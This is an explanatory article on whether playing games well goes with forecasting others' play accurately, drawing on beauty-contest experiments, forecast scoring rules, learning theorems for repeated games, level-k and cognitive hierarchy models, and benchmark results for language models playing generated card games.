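# Does playing a game well make an AI better at predicting how others will play it?

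## The two abilities and how each is measured

Economists use a game called the beauty contest to study how people reason about one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' picks, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, most often two thirds, wins. The name comes from a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which entrants had to pick the face that the other entrants would, on average, like best.

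In theory, the game's only solution is for everybody to pick zero. Nagel (1995) gives the argument in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. If any player picks a positive number, two thirds of the average must be below the highest number picked, so whoever picked that number could improve their chances by going lower. This rules out every positive number. But when Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in Bonn, nobody picked zero. The average was 36.73, and the best number to have picked was about 25. In a group like that, a player who worked out the solution and picked zero would have lost to anyone who picked a whole number from 1 to 48.

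Larger crowds with more time to think choose numbers closer to zero, but not close enough for zero to win. In 1997 the *Financial Times*, the Spanish daily *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* ran the game for their readers and received about 7,900 entries in total. The winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7, according to Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999) in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*. The same researchers looked at 50 *Spektrum* entrants whose comments gave the full reasoning that leads to zero. Of these, 21 entered a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers to allow for less thorough opponents, but most stayed below 10, which was still too low. Another 21 *Spektrum* readers had first tried the game on other people, such as friends or a school class. About half of them entered numbers between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants.

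*Strategic competence* is how well a player's choices do in a game, measured by payoff or by closeness to optimal play. *Predictive accuracy* is how closely a forecast matches what the other players actually do. One would expect the two abilities to go together, since someone who reasons well about a game should also reason well about the people playing it. The question of how closely they are linked applies to people, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models.

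### Some terms from game theory

In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A *strategy* is a plan for what to do at every point where the player has to move, and a *mixed strategy* is one that chooses at random with set probabilities, such as playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. One strategy *dominates* another if it never does worse, whatever the others do, and sometimes does better. In the two-thirds game, every number above 66.67 is dominated because two thirds of the average cannot exceed that. Even so, a tenth of Nagel's players in that version chose numbers above 67.

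A *best response* is the choice with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by switching alone. In the beauty contest, someone who expects an average of 37 should pick about 25. The equilibrium choice, zero, is a best response to the forecast that everybody else will pick zero, which is badly wrong for an ordinary group.

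In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software library for game research, explains that when such a game has two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the best possible worst-case return against any opponent. Equilibrium play has no such guarantee in the beauty contest. Game theory therefore raises two questions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* treats separately: whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes, and whether the theory predicts what people do.

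### Measuring play

The most direct measure of competence is payoff against a given population of players. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models play one another at 50 newly generated card games with betting, over 40,412 matches, and estimated each model's strength in chips per game relative to the field. GPT-6 Astra scored +0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B, far behind all the others, scored −2.56. Such scores depend on who else is playing; for example, 25 would have been an excellent entry in Bonn but a poor one in the *Financial Times*.

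*Exploitability* measures how well someone plays without depending on a population of opponents. It is the average amount a player would lose to an opponent who knows their strategy and plays the best response to it. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. That opponent gains an average of 0.25 a round if a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 1, but would gain nothing on average against a player who throws all three equally often. In large games, nobody can compute the perfect opponent. *NashPG* (2025), a paper on training programs to play equilibria, reports exact exploitability for two small poker games. For larger games, it instead reports results against a new program trained to beat the fixed player, along with head-to-head results over 1,024 games. The trained opponent gives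 only a lower bound on exploitability, because it can miss weaknesses that a perfect opponent would find.

A finer measure scores each move by its *regret*, which is how much less it earns than the best move available at that point. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their games exactly and scored models' decisions in those games against equilibrium play. 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret.

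Zero regret against an equilibrium opponent does not make a player safe against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock has zero regret against someone who mixes the three throws evenly, because every throw earns the same on average, but loses every round to an opponent who notices and throws paper. Similarly, in the card games, the strongest models almost always give the same answer at points where equilibrium play would randomise. The resulting loss looks small, since a best response gains only about 0.06 chips a deal against the top group when a model's other moves are held at equilibrium.

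### Measuring forecasts

None of these measures records what a player expected. Someone who picks 33 in the two-thirds game might expect an average of 50 or might just like the number 33. Expectations do affect choices. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 participants picked 29 on average against other people and 23 against language models, under the same rules. But choices also depend on what players want and how well they understand the game, so experimenters often ask players for their forecasts directly and pay them for accuracy.

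Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, survey the ways of doing this. The usual tool is a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which a person who wants to maximise expected earnings does best by reporting what they really believe. Under one common version, someone who reports probability r for an event receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it happens and 1 − r² if it does not. If their true belief is p, their expected payment is

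p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²).

The slope of the expected score in r is 2(p − r), which is zero only when r = p. People who dislike risk have a reason to report something different from what they believe, and several newer methods reward people with chances of winning a prize to avoid this problem.

The simplest way to score a forecast is the *hit rate*, the share of cases in which the action the forecaster thought most likely is the one that occurred. Chess researchers call it move-matching accuracy. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects it for comparing models of human play because it ignores the probabilities assigned to the other actions.

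Two forecasters can have the same hit rate even when one's probabilities are much less accurate. Suppose ten people choose whether to cooperate or defect, and seven cooperate. Ana forecast a 70% chance of cooperation for each person, and Ben forecast 99%. Both thought cooperation was more likely every time, so both have a hit rate of 70%. The *log score* is the average natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and values nearer zero are better. Ana's is 0.7 ln 0.70 + 0.3 ln 0.30 = −0.61. Ben's is 0.7 ln 0.99 + 0.3 ln 0.01 = −1.39, which is worse than the −0.69 he would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

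The difference affects how they play. If both are offered a bet in which they win 1 point if the next person cooperates and lose 4 points if that person defects, Ana expects to lose 0.5 points and declines, while Ben expects to gain 0.95 points and accepts. Ana's estimate is right if the next person is like the first ten.

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, list seven measures in common use and point out that they do not always agree on which forecast is better. Two of them, applied to Ana and Ben, show how far the disagreement can go. The *error rate* is the average probability that a forecaster placed on things that did not happen. The *squared distance* adds up, over the possible actions, the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency.

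| Measure | Ana (70%) | Ben (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (higher is better) | 70% | 70% |
| Log score (nearer zero is better) | −0.61 | −1.39 |
| Error rate (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 0 | 0.17 |

Ben has the better error rate, although Ana's forecast matched the group exactly. d'Eon and colleagues recommend the squared distance, partly because a perfect forecast then scores zero. Ana's log score is −0.61 rather than zero because people made different choices, and no constant forecast could have beaten it. The log score also penalizes misplaced certainty without limit, so anyone who forecasts the beauty contest by its equilibrium, with probability 1 on zero, gets a score of minus infinity as soon as one person picks something else.

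Studies of language models often report the *correlation* between a model's probabilities and human choices. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) correlates the probability a model puts on, say, "accept" rather than "reject" with what people did or, where many people faced the same problem, with the share who chose each option. Correlation shows whether a model gives higher probabilities in situations where more people accept, but not whether those probabilities are close to the actual rates. If people accept three offers at rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, forecasts of 45%, 50% and 55% correlate perfectly with those rates but miss two of them by 25 points.

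When the forecast is a number, as in the beauty contest, the natural measure of error is the distance between the predicted average and the true one. Forecasts of mixed strategies can be measured similarly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares a model's belief about its opponent with the probabilities the opponent actually uses, and scores the model's payoffs separately. With two possible actions, the paper's distance measure is the difference between the believed and actual probability of either action, so a model that believes its opponent plays an action 50% of the time is off by 0.2 if the true rate is 70%.

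Playing and predicting need separate scores because judging a model by its moves alone can overstate how well it predicts its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tests whether a language model can identify what type of opponent it faces in repeated games where each side cooperates or defects. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model's identification accuracy was only 0.26, yet it chose the optimal action with probability 0.87. Constant defection is the safe choice when a player doesn't know the opponent's type, and it was also the optimal choice against this opponent.

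### The kinds of language model

A *base model* has learned only to predict text, much of it written by people. A *post-trained model* is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers that raters or graders prefer; Shapira and colleagues call such models "aligned". A *reasoning model* has been trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, efforts to improve capabilities increasingly focus on post-training. Stronger models today have therefore often moved further from plain text prediction, which makes it harder to tell what causes any change in their forecasts.

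### Three claims

The idea that good play brings good prediction can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that *better players are better forecasters*. To test it, researchers need both scores from the same people, and preferably some measure of general ability, since quick learners may do well at everything. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one player guessing game*, collected both scores from 80 participants. Each first played a two-thirds game alone, choosing both numbers, which tests understanding of the rules with no opponent to predict. They then played a two-player version, and afterwards forecast the choices of the other 19 people in the room by placing 19 tokens in 20 bins, earning ten cents for each correct token. The 31% who solved the solo game placed more tokens correctly than the rest. But they did not earn significantly more in the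 two-player game, because nearly all of them played zero when the best number was close to 9. The experiment therefore shows better players forecasting better only if "better" means closer to equilibrium, since the solvers were not better players by payoff.

Another is that *stronger AI models are better forecasters*. Testing this would require scoring several models on both their play and their forecasts of the same set of human choices. The *GENSTRAT* tournament ranks models by play, but someone would have to collect the forecasts. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause, because strong and weak models typically also differ in size, in the text they learned from and in their later training. Any of these might raise both scores without either ability helping the other.

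The most demanding claim is that *training a given system to play better improves its forecasts*. Testing it requires comparing the same system before and after that training. Shapira and colleagues come close to this with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, each pair from a single provider, tested on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. But developers generally post-train models to give answers that people approve of rather than to win games, so these pairs are only indirect evidence for or against the claim. A cleaner experiment would train a copy of a model on game payoffs alone, then ask the copy and the original the same forecasting questions.

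The claim about training could fail even if the other two hold. Suppose a program learns the two-thirds game by playing copies of itself. Its guesses will tend towards zero, which is correct play against those copies. If it then assumes that humans play the same way, it will predict an average near zero for them too, and its predictions will get worse as its play approaches equilibrium.

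## When good play needs a forecast of the opponent

A player can do badly in a game by misjudging the opponent, or by choosing badly given what they expected. To separate the two, let q stand for the probabilities with which the opponent actually chooses each action, and p for the probabilities the player believes. Let u(a, q) be the average payoff of action a against q, and let a*(p) be the best response to the belief p. Compared with the best available choice, a player who takes action a loses

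max u(·, q) − u(a, q) = [max u(·, q) − u(a*(p), q)] + [u(a*(p), q) − u(a, q)].

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the *forecast loss*, which is what the player would lose even if they responded perfectly to their belief. The rest is the *response loss*, the further loss from not responding perfectly.

Against the earlier opponent, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper earns an average of +0.25 a round, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. A player who wrongly believes that this opponent favours scissors should throw rock, which gives a forecast loss of 0.25 compared with paper. If the player mistakenly throws scissors instead, there is also a response loss of 0.25. If the player mistakenly throws paper, the response loss is −0.25 and the total loss is zero, because the two errors cancel out. A perfect result therefore doesn't show that the player forecast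 well.

A player with a poor forecast can't expect to do better than one with an accurate forecast, but may do just as well. Someone who thinks this opponent throws rock 90% of the time is far off, but still makes the best choice, which is paper. A wrong forecast lowers a player's expected payoff only if it changes their choice, and how easily that happens depends on the game.

### Which games need a forecast

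Some games can be played well without forecasting what the opponent will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 more if they defect. If the game is played once and a player cares only about these payoffs, defecting is the best choice whatever they expect the other player to do, so a wrong forecast never lowers their payoff.

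In coordination games, by contrast, playing well depends on forecasting the other player. Suppose two people lose each other in a station with a north and a south exit, and each gets 1 point if they pick the same exit and 0 otherwise. The rules favour neither exit. If the other person goes north 70% of the time, a player who puts that chance at 45% will go south and meet them 30% of the time instead of 70%, which lowers the player's average score by 0.4. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of 0.5 whatever the other person does, but that is half of what each could get by coordinating.

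In the beauty contest, a player can understand the rules perfectly and still lose because of a bad forecast. Someone in Nagel's Bonn sessions who picked zero because they expected everybody else to pick zero would have responded correctly to their forecast, so their whole loss would have come from the forecast being wrong.

Two-player zero-sum games are a special case, because a player can play them safely without any forecast. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let x and y be the two players' mixed strategies, and let u(x, y) be the average payoff to the player choosing x. If each player has finitely many strategies to mix between, then

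max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

The left side is what a player can secure if they announce their mix and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The right side is what the player gets if the opponent announces first. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever announces a single throw first loses, but if both players can mix, the order makes no difference and both sides equal 0. The player secures this value by mixing the three throws evenly, which wins, loses and ties a third of the time each, whatever the opponent does. A player can work out this mix from the rules without knowing anything about the opponent.

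But safe play isn't always the most profitable. Against the opponent who favours rock, the even mix earns 0.25 a round less than paper. To get that extra amount, the player needs a forecast and has to take a risk, because the opponent may switch to scissors. (The guarantee also fails in games with more than two players, which matters for programs trained by self-play.)

In a tournament with weak players, these missed winnings add up. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests learning programs against a collection of bots from past tournaments. The even mix would average zero against each bot. The best agent trained by self-play reached an aggregate score of 149, while an agent that trained against the bots, and could learn to identify them, reached 247. Even that agent couldn't beat the two best bots, which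 programmers had written by hand more than 20 years earlier.

### Language models at new card games

The games in *GENSTRAT* are two-player and zero-sum, so a language model could in principle play them safely without forecasting its opponent's play. Shadarevian and colleagues generated the games by computer so that models could not have memorised solutions, and included features such as auctions and chances to peek at the opponent's hand. Nine of the twelve models played in April and May 2026, and the other three, which were newer, joined in September. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats.

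Ten models also played against the equilibrium strategy in the 27 solved games. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. Breaking even here does not require predicting the opponent. In a zero-sum game, any move that the equilibrium strategy sometimes makes is also a best response to that strategy, so a model only has to avoid the moves it never makes.

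One of the 50 games shows what a player can miss this way. It uses a jack, a queen and a king, and both players learn who holds the queen. The other player therefore has the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13, and the holder of the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both derived this in their written reasoning. But most of the field hardly ever bluffed, so GPT-5.4 happened to be right to fold the queen. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always called with the queen. Over many deals, an equilibrium player would win those chips back when holding the king, since Llama would call then too, but a player who expected the call would never have bluffed. Astra ranked first overall but scored −0.95 chips a game here, though against few opponents.

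A separate test measured how much such knowledge helps a player. Three language models wrote complete strategy programs for both seats of 20 games, and other models then played against the programs. In the disclosed version, a player's instructions included the opponent's program and a plain-language description of it. In the hidden version, the player saw only the rules of the game. On the same deals, players won an average of 0.72 more chips per game in the disclosed version (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30).

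For five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues worked out the best and worst possible responses to each program. They then scored each model's efficiency from 0, for the worst response, to 1, for the best. Three models played both versions.

| Model | Efficiency, program disclosed | Efficiency, program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

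Scores just above 1 come from sampling error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played only the disclosed version, scored 0.98.

The comparison separates forecasting from responding because disclosure gives the player a correct forecast. The descriptions were good enough to provide one, since independent readers who saw only the descriptions of Claude's programs correctly predicted the program's move in all 755 situations sampled. With p equal to q, there is no loss from the forecast, and any remaining loss comes from the response. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing under disclosure, so their shortfalls of about 0.2 and 0.3 in the hidden version came from not knowing what the opponent would do. Llama lost about half of the available range even when shown the program. Sobotka and colleagues study this kind of failure to act on correct information.

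The shortfalls don't show how bad the models' forecasts were, though. Nobody could work out an unfamiliar program from the few moves of one deal, so even a player who made the best possible guesses would score below 1 in the hidden version. It would be fairer to compare the models' scores with that player's, which the study doesn't give.

The test also gives weak evidence that the stronger models do not owe their rank to better forecasts. If they did, telling every player the opponent's strategy should narrow the gap between strong and weak players. One extra chip of tournament rating went with 1.10 extra chips against disclosed programs and 0.92 against hidden ones, so the gap did not narrow. However, the difference is well within the margin of error, and only three models played the hidden version. Weaker models may also make less use of what they are told, which would keep the gap wide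 even if they had been the worse forecasters.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. A language model judge scored the reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 on how far it considered the opponent, the player's own private cards and the later course of the deal. On the opponent scale, 0 meant the reasoning ignored the opponent and 3 meant it considered what the opponent expected the player to do. An extra point for reasoning about private cards was associated with 0.59 more chips in the games that demand it most than in the games that demand it least. The equivalent figure was 0.69 for planning and 0.08 for reasoning about the opponent, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Three other judges, from different model families, produced the same pattern. These are only associations, since a model may write more about its cards when they happen to decide the deal.

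All of these results come from single deals. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know who they were playing, so they could base a forecast only on general expectations and a few visible moves. Thinking hard about an opponent is unlikely to help much with so little information. The results are therefore little evidence of how well these models would predict an opponent they had watched for 50 rounds.

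In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied a repeated version of hide-and-seek in which each player picks one of two options and the seeker wins if the choices match. The opponents were programs that tried to anticipate the model's moves, and the researchers could see each program's exact beliefs and probabilities. On a fixed set of recorded histories, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time. When the researchers also told it what the opponent believed about its next move, its success rate rose to 96.3%. The test covered only 54 decisions from six matches, but it suggests that forecasting can remain the weak point even when the model has a history to learn from. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's beliefs before forecasting did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate.

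Some evidence does link winning to better models of the opponent. For *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers searched for short programs that reproduce how people and language models play repeatedly against bots. The program that fitted people tracked only how often the bot had made each move. The programs that fitted Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 tracked more complex patterns in the bots' past moves, which the paper suggests is why the two models won more often than people. However, the researchers inferred this from the models' moves and did not ask the models to forecast what the bots would do.

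### When both players are learning

Repeated play gives each player evidence about the other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and best-respond to them will learn to predict each other, provided that their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". This means that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using for the whole repeated game. Under these conditions, the players end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium.

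Players can't meet this condition just by keeping an open mind, because no one can be open to every strategy. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of one half or less, and plays Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. So players have to restrict the strategies they take seriously, and the question is whether they can do so without already knowing what their opponent will do.

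Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that this is often impossible. He supposes that each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those below some level of complexity. The set has to be neutral, which means roughly that:

- it does not depend on the payoffs, and the same criteria apply to both players;
- if it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped;
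- giving a player more actions does not shrink it;
- for every strategy that randomises, it contains a version that does not.

Nachbar proves that if neither player has a dominant action and both care little enough about the future, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every conventional strategy and also have a best response that is itself conventional. In some games, including rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are.

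In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In an example from Nachbar, each player thinks the other will either always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every round. The natural best response is to watch the first round and then keep playing whatever beats the side the opponent showed. But this strategy isn't one of the three, so neither player expects it. Say the matcher starts with tails and the other player with heads. From the second round on, the matcher shows heads to match the other's heads, and the other player shows heads to differ from the matcher's tails, so the matcher wins every round. The loser has seen the matcher show tails once and then heads, concludes that the matcher must be tossing a coin, and sees no reason to change.

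Adding more strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best response then becomes more complicated too. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the theorem. Nachbar claims only that good reasoning and an open mind don't guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction must fail in practice.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Nachbar's proof relies on an opponent he calls an "evil twin", whose strategy defeats the player's own. In many games the evil twin also hurts itself, and a player need not predict an opponent who would never behave that way. Norman requires only that players learn to predict the play that results when both choose well. With this weaker requirement, he shows that learning can succeed in coordination games, where both players gain from becoming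 predictable. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the conflict remains if players are not too patient, because a good opponent wants to beat the other player.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without restricting what the players believe. They assume that the players don't know each other's payoffs. In their example, two people play matching pennies for treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

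Suppose A is confident that B will show tails. A, who wants to match, will then certainly show tails. If B is good at predicting A, B will see this coming and show heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when the two options are exactly equal in value. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, this requires

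0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milk shake),

where u is B's own liking for each outcome. B can have only finitely many different forecasts at any given point, since they depend on the history so far. If B's tastes could be any numbers within some range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round, but the full theorem also covers players who look ahead. It applies to a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, with a small random amount added to each payoff before play begins. Each player is perfectly rational, sees only their own payoffs, and learns only from the actions they observe. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability 1 play never settles near an equilibrium and at least one player never learns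 to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero.

The theorem depends on the players being perfectly rational, but real players may randomise between options that are merely close in value. As Norman notes, Yuichi Noguchi showed in 2015 that if players respond in this smoother, nearly optimal way, suitable starting beliefs can lead them close to equilibrium, even when payoffs include small random amounts.

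Another reply keeps the players fully rational and changes what they can compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) to construct a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The strategies use a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that programs can consult about what other programs, or they themselves, will do. The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem because some of its randomising strategies have no non-random version in the set. It avoids Foster and Young's because the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value. In matching pennies, players who give almost no weight to future payoffs then end up choosing heads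 or tails with nearly equal probability. A computer could approximate the oracle ever more closely, but could never determine how close the approximation was. The result therefore proves that mutual prediction is possible in principle, but doesn't provide a practical way to learn it.

Both impossibility theorems concern players who adapt to each other. They don't rule out a player learning to predict an opponent who follows a fixed rule, like the programs in *GENSTRAT*, or an outsider predicting how the game will go on average. Foster and Young describe players who each assume the other will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and who choose the best response to that. In matching pennies, the long-run frequency of heads approaches one half, so an observer who forecasts 50% will be right about the frequencies even while the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

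## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models and what they imply about forecasting

When people play a game only once, they have no past moves to learn from, so they have to forecast each other's play from the rules and from what they know about people. Economists use two models, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, to describe how far people take this reasoning. In both, some players don't think about the others at all, some respond to those players, some respond to the responders, and so on. But the models have opposite implications about whether reasoning further makes a player's forecast more accurate.

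### The level-k model

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed the level-k model in papers from 1994 and 1995, and Nagel applied the same idea to the beauty contest. A level-0 player does not reason about others and picks any number from 0 to 100 at random, so the average level-0 pick is 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0, expects an average of 50, and picks two thirds of that, which is 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is level 1, expects 33.3, and picks 22.2. In general, a level-k player picks

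50 · (2/3)^k

and expects an average of 50 · (2/3)^(k−1). As k grows, both numbers approach the equilibrium of zero.

These formulas ignore the effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of 15, someone who expects the other 14 to average 50 should pick 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that participants made this correction.

The experiment used ten groups of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds with the same fraction, which was one half in three groups, two thirds in four, and four thirds in three. After each round, the experimenter wrote all the numbers, their average and the target on a blackboard, and the closest player won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13).

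Using several fractions helped show where people's reasoning starts. Someone who reasons by ruling out dominated numbers starts from 100 rather than 50. When the fraction is one half, this leads to 50, 25 and 12.5, which are also the level-0, level-1 and level-2 picks, so the data can't separate the two methods. When the fraction is four thirds, no number is dominated and someone who starts from 100 stays there, while a level-1 player picks 66.7. The median pick in those groups was 66.

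In the one-half and two-thirds groups, almost half of the first-round picks were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and few fell in between. Across all ten groups, only 6% to 10% of players reasoned to level 3 or beyond. In the two-thirds groups, the best number was about 25, at the edge of the band from 20 to 25 that Nagel assigned to level 2. About a quarter of the players picked a number in that band. The deepest reasoners therefore did worse than players who reasoned about one step further than the typical player.

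Picks fell over the four rounds, and by the last round the medians in the two-thirds groups were between 3 and 10. Nagel found that players moved closer to equilibrium mostly because they started from the lower averages on the blackboard, not because they reasoned more deeply. The most common pick stayed at about level 2 throughout when measured from the previous round's average instead of from 50.

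To see what the model implies about forecasts, suppose that 20% of a large group are level 0, 40% are level 1, 30% are level 2 and 10% are level 3. The average pick is

0.2 · 50 + 0.4 · 33.3 + 0.3 · 22.2 + 0.1 · 14.8 = 31.5.

Level-1 players expect 50, which is 18.5 too high. Level-2 players expect 33.3, which is only 1.8 too high. Level-3 players expect 22.2, which is 9.3 too low, because they assume everyone else is level 2 when many players are below that. Someone who expects the equilibrium of 0 is 31.5 too low. So accuracy rises from level 1 to level 2 and then falls.

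### The cognitive hierarchy model

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what players believe about each other. A step-k player in their model thinks that the others are a mixture of all the lower steps, from 0 to k−1. The share of players who take j steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution,

f(j) = e^(−τ) τ^j / j!,

where τ is the average number of steps. Under this distribution, step-j players are τ/j times as common as step-(j−1) players, so each further step is harder to reach than the one before. The reason for choosing it is that working memory limits how far people can reason.

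A step-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower groups, but doesn't realise that anyone else takes k steps or more. If x_j is the average pick of step-j players, a step-k player expects an average of

m_k = [f(0)x_0 + … + f(k−1)x_(k−1)] / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)]

and picks x_k = (2/3)m_k.

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A step-1 player expects 50 and picks 33.3, as in the level-k model. A step-2 player believes that 40% of the others are step 0 and 60% are step 1, and so expects 0.4 · 50 + 0.6 · 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives the same proportions before fitting both models to language models' choices. A step-3 player expects 35.9 and a step-4 player 34.3. The true average across all players is 33.5.

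| Level or step | Level-k forecast (true average 31.5) | Error | Cognitive hierarchy forecast (true average 33.5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 18.5 | 50.0 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 0.8 |
| Expects equilibrium | 0 | 31.5 | 0 | 33.5 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason further always forecast better. Their picks approach 22.3, two thirds of people's average pick, rather than zero.

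### Why the two models differ

The pattern differs between the two examples because the players' beliefs differ, not because the population shares do. If players in the Poisson population held level-k beliefs, the average would be 30.3, and levels 1 to 4 would miss it by 19.7, 3.0, 8.1 and 15.5. If players in the 20-40-30-10 population held cognitive hierarchy beliefs, the average would be 33.4, and steps 1 to 3 would miss it by 16.6, 5.5 and 1.2.

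One way to measure the error in a forecaster's beliefs is to add up the gaps between the believed and actual shares of each type of player. In both models, this total is twice the share of players whose type the forecaster rules out. Half of it comes from the ruled-out types, which the forecaster gives a share of zero. The other half comes from the remaining types, whose believed shares are too large by the same amount overall.

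In the cognitive hierarchy model, a step-k player rules out only players who reason at least k steps. With τ = 1.5, step 1 players rule out 78% of the population, step 2 players 44%, step 3 players 19% and step 4 players 7%. In the level-k model, a player rules out everyone except those at level k−1. In the 20-40-30-10 population, level 1 players rule out 80%, level 2 players 60%, level 3 players 70% and level 4 players 90%. Camerer and colleagues describe the expectations in their own model as "increasingly rational" and those in level-k as "increasingly irrational", although level-k expectations get worse only for players who expect others to be above the most common level.

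In both models, everyone above the bottom level chooses the best response to their forecast, so the players who forecast best also get the highest payoffs. In the level-k example, the winning number is 21.0, and the level-2 pick of 22.2 is closer to it than any other level's. The models differ on whether more steps of reasoning improve forecasts or payoffs.

The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that deeper reasoners forecast better, so it isn't evidence that they do. "A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" cites research on overconfidence to support the idea that people overlook others who think as hard as they do, but it simply assumes that players know the relative numbers of people who think less. Without this knowledge, extra steps of reasoning may not help much. In a group with τ = 1.5, a step-4 player who thought τ was 0.55 would expect an average of 42.6 and miss by 9.1, a larger error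 than that of a step-2 player who knows the right proportions.

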